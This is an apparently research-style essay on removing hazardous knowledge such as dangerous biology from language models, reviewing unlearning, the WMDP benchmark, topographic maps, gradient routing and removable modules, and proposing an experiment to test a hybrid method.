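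### What removal has to achieve

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations on the same inputs before and after unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. The activations stayed very similar for the first two thirds of the layers and diverged only in the later ones. The model still encoded the sensitive information and had mostly changed how it turned that information into an answer, so removing the knowledge would require changing the encoding too.

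Removal also has to spare useful knowledge nearby. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) notes that making vaccines and making biological weapons require overlapping knowledge. Removing everything a model knows about viruses would make it safe in this respect, but of little use to a doctor.

Removal would also have to withstand retraining. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and knowledge that was only hidden tends to come back quickly. A model that never had the knowledge must learn it from scratch, so researchers often compare removal methods with data filtering, which means leaving the hazardous text out of training.

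Finally, the method should work without a complete list of hazards. Filtering is weak here. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) filtered hazardous biology out of a model's training text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier could catch 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering at that setting discards more than 8 percent of the training data and still misses some hazards.

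### Measuring removal with WMDP

The usual test for the first two requirements is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The first version had 4,157 questions. The version that *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes has about 3,670, with roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

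Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is textbook knowledge, such as what mitochondria do, and the highest is direct instructions for causing harm. Their questions come from the middle level, which is expert knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, resembles it or forms one component of it. A model without this middle level probably lacks the highest level too, but a model that has all the facts may still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

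Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. Researchers usually also run MMLU, a broad four-option exam in school and professional subjects, to check what other knowledge survives. Suppose a lesion lowers a model's WMDP score from 65 to 30 percent and its MMLU score from 60 to 57 percent. The model has lost 88 percent of its above-chance score on WMDP (35 of 40 points) but only 9 percent on MMLU (3 of 35 points). A steep fall in virology could still barely change the MMLU average, so the subjects closest to the hazard need separate scores.

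The target score on WMDP is 25 percent, which is what random guessing would get on its four-choice questions. A score of 5 percent would be a bad sign, since a model can avoid the right answer that reliably only if it can tell which answer is right.

Even a score of 25 percent can't show that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues developed an unlearning method alongside the benchmark and reported that neither linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) nor adversarial prompts could recover the knowledge. But when Shilov and colleagues tested RMU, the method from this work that later studies use, a little retraining restored it. Resistance to retraining therefore has to be tested separately.

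### What a map would offer

AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that a spatial loss makes clusters compact enough to suppress as a unit, whereas an ordinary network has no such target. Binhuraib and colleagues consider spatial organization one reason the brain is easier to interpret than an ordinary deep network. Rathi and colleagues say the clusters in TopoLM correspond to groupings of text that a person can recognize. A developer could therefore inspect a patch before deleting it.

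The greater advantage is that a patch can include relevant units that a localizer missed, so deleting the whole patch could make up for an incomplete list of hazards. Suppose a developer has examples of text about five dangerous pathogens, and the units that respond to them share a patch. Deleting that patch might also remove much of what the model knows about a sixth pathogen that the developer didn't think to include.

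Lesioning a patch removes hazardous knowledge only if that knowledge is stored nowhere else, and a spatial loss doesn't ensure that. TopoLM's loss is local, so it doesn't penalize a second copy elsewhere on the sheet. It also doesn't compare units on different sheets.

Topo-Omni has a single sheet, but AlKhamissi and colleagues limited their search for visual regions to the vision encoder. Without this limit, they also found regions selective for visual categories in the language module. Similarly, in the earlier topographic model from *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders* (2021), each image activated the region for its own category most strongly, but its representation was still distributed over the rest of the model's single sheet.

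Evidence from another kind of clustering is also discouraging. Roland and colleagues describe work by Golechha and others, who trained networks with a loss that favored non-interacting clusters of units. This encourages modules more directly than a spatial loss does. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters didn't become more specialized for particular tasks.

Another problem is that a smooth map groups facts by similarity, so hazardous facts end up close to harmless facts from the same field as well as to each other. In the earlier Gaussian example with centres 2 apart, removing 95 percent of one capability also removed at least 36 percent of its neighbour, whatever the shape of the lesion. Hazardous and ordinary virology may well be closer together than that.

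Hazardous and safe knowledge may not even have separate centres on the map. A fact is hazardous because of what someone could do with it, and a paper about a dangerous use can look much like a paper about a safe one. A loss computed only from unit responses contains no information about this distinction. A large enough topographic model might form a patch for biology, or even for virology, although the published maps show only broader divisions such as animate and inanimate. A patch for just the part of virology that a developer wants to remove seems much less likely.

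### Does finding knowledge help to remove it?

Lesioning a patch assumes that the place where knowledge shows up is the right place to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this assumption for single facts in language models and found that editing some other places worked better than editing the ones localization had picked out. Researchers had been locating a fact, changing the weights there until the model gave a different answer, and taking the successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place.

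This makes sense because an edit only has to change the model's answer, which is possible at many points between the question and the output. Changing the last step of a calculation changes the result, even if the important work happened earlier. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores a fact. Removal is harder because the fact has to be erased everywhere it is stored.

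Results since then have been more encouraging for broad capabilities. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that disabling certain small sets of attention heads impairs specific capabilities, although its aim was to locate the capabilities and not to remove them reliably. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that splits a model's parameters into simpler components, finds those that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, edits them and puts the parameters back together. *LACUNA* (2026) is a testbed for measuring how precisely unlearning methods localize what they remove.

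But locations can go out of date when the model is trained further, a problem that *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines. In that paper, methods that used gradients were better than others at picking out components that would still matter after the training. Choosing a disc from a selectivity map uses no gradients. If a developer deletes the disc and then trains the model to be a helpful assistant, the remaining units may take over some of what the deleted units did.

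*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) notes that when other researchers pruned models to remove a concept, the models relearned it very quickly with further training. Cloud and colleagues suspect this is because it is so difficult to identify exactly the right units after training. Deleting a patch is also a form of pruning, so it could fail in the same way. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) makes the more general point that trained models aren't organized in a way that suits removing specific capabilities precisely.

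### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which spares developers from searching for the units that store hazardous knowledge. The developer chooses some units before training and routes the updates from hazardous text to them.

Normally every weight changes a little after each batch of text, in proportion to its gradient. Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by a mask m that depends on the text. For a unit with activation h, the network computes

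h′ = m · h + (1 − m) · stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h, but the training algorithm treats it as a constant. Whatever m is, h′ equals h, so the model's predictions don't change. Only the learning does. If h is 5 and m is 0, the unit still passes on 5, but no gradient flows back through it, so the weights that produced the 5 stay as they were.

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

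1. Expand. They add new units to some of the layers.
2. Route. They train the model from scratch. On the chosen words, the masks stop or slow learning in the original units of those layers, so the new units do most of it. The masks can even be slightly negative, which makes the original units unlearn.
3. Ablate. They delete the new units, then train the model briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

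This works better than one might expect because routing one word can also affect where a model represents related words. In a small experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the masks had only ever applied to "California".

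They call this absorption. The routed examples train units that are useful for a whole topic, and those units then help to predict related text even when it is unlabeled. This reduces the error on that text, which leaves less for other units to learn. A spatial loss has no comparable effect because it doesn't discourage a model from learning the same thing in a second place.

Absorption matters most when labels are missing. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a model with 28 million parameters. With complete labels, data filtering was the hardest method to undo by retraining. When some of the forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. But it also made the model perform worse on other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text they routed.

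Their largest test used a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology to 80 units in each of the first eight layers, and measured the loss on biology text from the WMDP project and on ordinary educational web pages.

| Change in loss | WMDP biology text | Ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting the units | +1.69 | +1.94 |
| After repair and brief relearning | +0.18 | +0.03 |

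Deletion alone hurt the model's performance on ordinary text slightly more than on biology. Selectivity appeared only after the repair, when the model regained most of its general ability but less of its biology. The 0.18 rise in biology loss makes perplexity about 20 percent higher, compared with 3 percent for the 0.03 rise on ordinary text, which is a real but modest difference. When Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, the biology loss was still 0.17 higher, so the model had lost more than those words.

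### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues improved the method in 2025. Their version, selective gradient masking, computes gradients for the whole network as usual, then discards those for the weights it is meant to protect. Cloud and colleagues masked activations instead, which also disturbs the gradients of earlier layers and doesn't protect a unit's outgoing weights.

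They set aside a small set of removable weights in every layer and divided the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Ordinary weights | Removable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as hazardous | Active, but don't learn | Active and learn |
| Labelled as harmless | Active and learn | Switched off |
| Unlabelled | Active and learn | Active and learn |

The training in the second row prepares the model for having its removable weights deleted. The model regularly has to predict harmless text with those weights switched off, so it can't come to depend on them for that text.

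In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues used biology as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7 percent of the text. The removable part was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. They compared this model with two trained on filtered text, one without the articles labelled as biology and the other also without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

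At any given level of general performance, the model with selective gradient masking was worse at biology than either filtered model, as intended. It knew more about medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strictly filtered model, but less than the other filtered model. Its general performance was about the same as that of an ordinary model trained with 5 percent less computing power.

It also resisted relearning. Recovering the lost biology knowledge took about seven times as much retraining as after RMU, and roughly as much as for the strictly filtered model. Some of this resistance may come from the model being slightly weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance. In that comparison, its relearning curve eventually joined that of the model with the weaker filter.

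One experiment measured how much hazardous knowledge leaks into the ordinary weights when some labels are missing, using a model of English and Spanish stories and treating Spanish as the hazard. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words) without masking. After deletion, it retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 0.7 percent of that number, or 965,000 tokens. The leak also shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

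However, Spanish is easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology. The Wikipedia test removed biology as a whole rather than only the hazardous part. The models were also too small for a meaningful WMDP score.

### Removable modules in larger models

In 2026, Roland and colleagues extended the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module for each hazardous field to every feed-forward layer. When the model trains on virology text, its core and its virology module are both active. The text always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in their main experiment). The developer can then switch each module on or off separately, so a model with four modules has 16 possible settings.

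They measured performance with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = steps an ordinary model needs to reach the tested model's loss / steps in its full training

Both numbers come from a smooth curve fitted to the ordinary model's training. A ratio of 1 means the tested model is as good as the finished ordinary model, and 0.6 means it is as good as the ordinary model was 60 percent of the way through training.

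In a test with children's stories, the topics that the researchers kept had an average ratio of 0.95 with the modules, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. One of the removed topics had a ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.65 with filtering. A larger test used models with 800 million parameters and text about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The modules again came close to filtering, both in what they removed and in how well the removal withstood brief retraining. The modules needed one training run to cover the five settings in that test, while filtering needed five.

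Routing again did better than filtering when labels were missing. With only half of the data labelled, the average ratio for removed fields was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering.

A ratio of 0.60 is still far from zero, but the ratio may stay high even when the specialist knowledge is gone, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English, which the model learns from the rest of its training text. The ratio for removed fields did fall as models grew, perhaps because a larger model gets more of its advantage from specialist knowledge. Testing the models on facts would better show whether the knowledge is gone, but Roland and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text.

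Further work has scaled up the method and applied it to already trained models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports gradient routing in models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning, targeting unwanted behaviour instead of knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds new experts to an already trained mixture-of-experts model, moves hazardous knowledge into them by masking gradients, and then removes them. The researchers then apply a light round of RMU to the rest of the model, which suggests that some of the hazardous knowledge remains there.

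None of this solves the problem of overlap. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Anthropic, which collaborated on the modules, hasn't used them in any of its production models. Routing has an advantage over a smooth map because people decide which text counts as hazardous, so the border between hazardous and other knowledge at least starts out where they want it.

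### Combining labels with a map

A hybrid would reserve a region of a topographic sheet, use labels to route hazardous text there, and add a spatial loss to organize it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) built something similar on a very small scale in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. They trained networks to compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. About 83 of 96,064 training samples carried the label "red", and an extra loss pulled these samples towards the first of those numbers.

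When Fraser and Wielopolski deleted that number from a trained network, the reconstruction error for red rose from 0 to 0.33, about what a random colour would give. But the error for cyan, the opposite of red, also rose, by 0.34, apparently because the network had used the other end of the same scale for it. They then added a loss that pushed colours in general away from the first number. Deleting the number from the new network ruined its reconstruction of red but left cyan intact.

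So labels that pull a concept into one place aren't enough, and something must also keep other concepts out. Deletion still caused errors on colours similar to red, and these grew roughly with the cube of the similarity, so a colour with a similarity of 0.5 would have about an eighth of red's error. These results also come from the best networks out of 60, and the selectivity of deletion varied a good deal between runs.

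Adding a spatial loss to routing might organize the region internally, so that a developer could delete the part for one subject and keep the rest. It might also draw hazardous knowledge that the labels missed towards the edge of the region, where deleting a slightly larger disc would remove it. Absorption already captures much of this missed knowledge, so the spatial loss could help only with the remainder. It wouldn't make deletion easier, because with routing the developer already knows which units to delete.

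TopoLM's spatial loss could also do harm. An 8-by-8 region has 64 units, as many as Shilov and colleagues set aside in each feed-forward layer. Every unit in it is within four steps of the outside, and the neighbourhoods in the spatial loss reach five steps from their centre. The loss would therefore push every unit in the region to respond like some ordinary units outside it, while routing is meant to make the two groups differ. On hazardous text, the loss would also train the ordinary units to respond like the hazardous ones, unless the masks covered the gradients of both the spatial loss and the task loss.

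The developer could prevent this by sealing the border, applying the spatial loss separately inside and outside the region. A sealed border keeps the hazardous knowledge in, but the loss then doesn't draw missed knowledge nearby. With an open border, missed knowledge might gather near the region, but removing it would require a wider deletion that also removes more ordinary knowledge. It isn't obvious which is better.

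Selective gradient masking also creates a technical problem because it switches off the removable units for text labelled as harmless. A unit that is always at zero has no correlation with anything, so the map inside the region would have to form from hazardous and unlabelled text alone.

### An experiment to test the hybrid

Biology on Wikipedia would be a safe first target, and Shilov and colleagues have already shown what routing and filtering achieve there. A researcher could train six kinds of model with 254 million parameters:

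| Model | Use of labels | Spatial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | None |
| Topographic | None | Whole sheet |
| Filtered | Leave out biology | None |
| Routed | Send biology to a reserved region | None |
| Hybrid, open border | Send biology to a reserved region | Whole sheet |
| Hybrid, sealed border | Send biology to a reserved region | Separately inside and outside |

The four kinds that use labels would each need two versions, one with all the biology labels and one with half of them missing. Running each version three times makes 30 runs in total. A run on 3.7 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A single modern GPU can do that in about a day.

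In the routed and hybrid models, the researcher would delete the reserved region, then wider and wider areas around it. In the topographic model, they would use one set of articles to find the peak response to biology, then delete growing discs around the peak on every sheet. In the ordinary model, they would delete the same number of units in order of selectivity. Each model would then get the same short repair on harmless text.

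The researcher would measure each model's loss on three sets of new articles: biology; medicine, chemistry and the environment; and unrelated subjects. The researcher would need to compare models at the same loss on unrelated subjects, because a model that is worse at everything will also look worse at biology. The next step would be to measure how much retraining each model needs to recover its knowledge of biology, compared with the filtered model.

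Comparing the topographic model with the ordinary one would show whether a map helps without labels. I would be surprised if the map worked nearly as well as filtering, since copies of the knowledge elsewhere on the sheets should speed up relearning.

The more important comparison is between the hybrids and the routed model when half of the labels are missing. If a hybrid retains less biology knowledge after removal at the same general performance, the spatial loss is helping to remove knowledge that absorption missed. If both retain the same amount, there is no reason to add a map.

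A positive result would justify a second stage with models of several billion parameters, large enough for the intact versions to score well above chance (25 percent) on WMDP. With about 1,270 biology questions, a score near 25 percent has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the test could detect remaining knowledge that raises a lesioned model's score three or four points above chance. With only 408 chemistry questions, the standard error is 2.1 points, and the test would miss an effect of that size about half the time.
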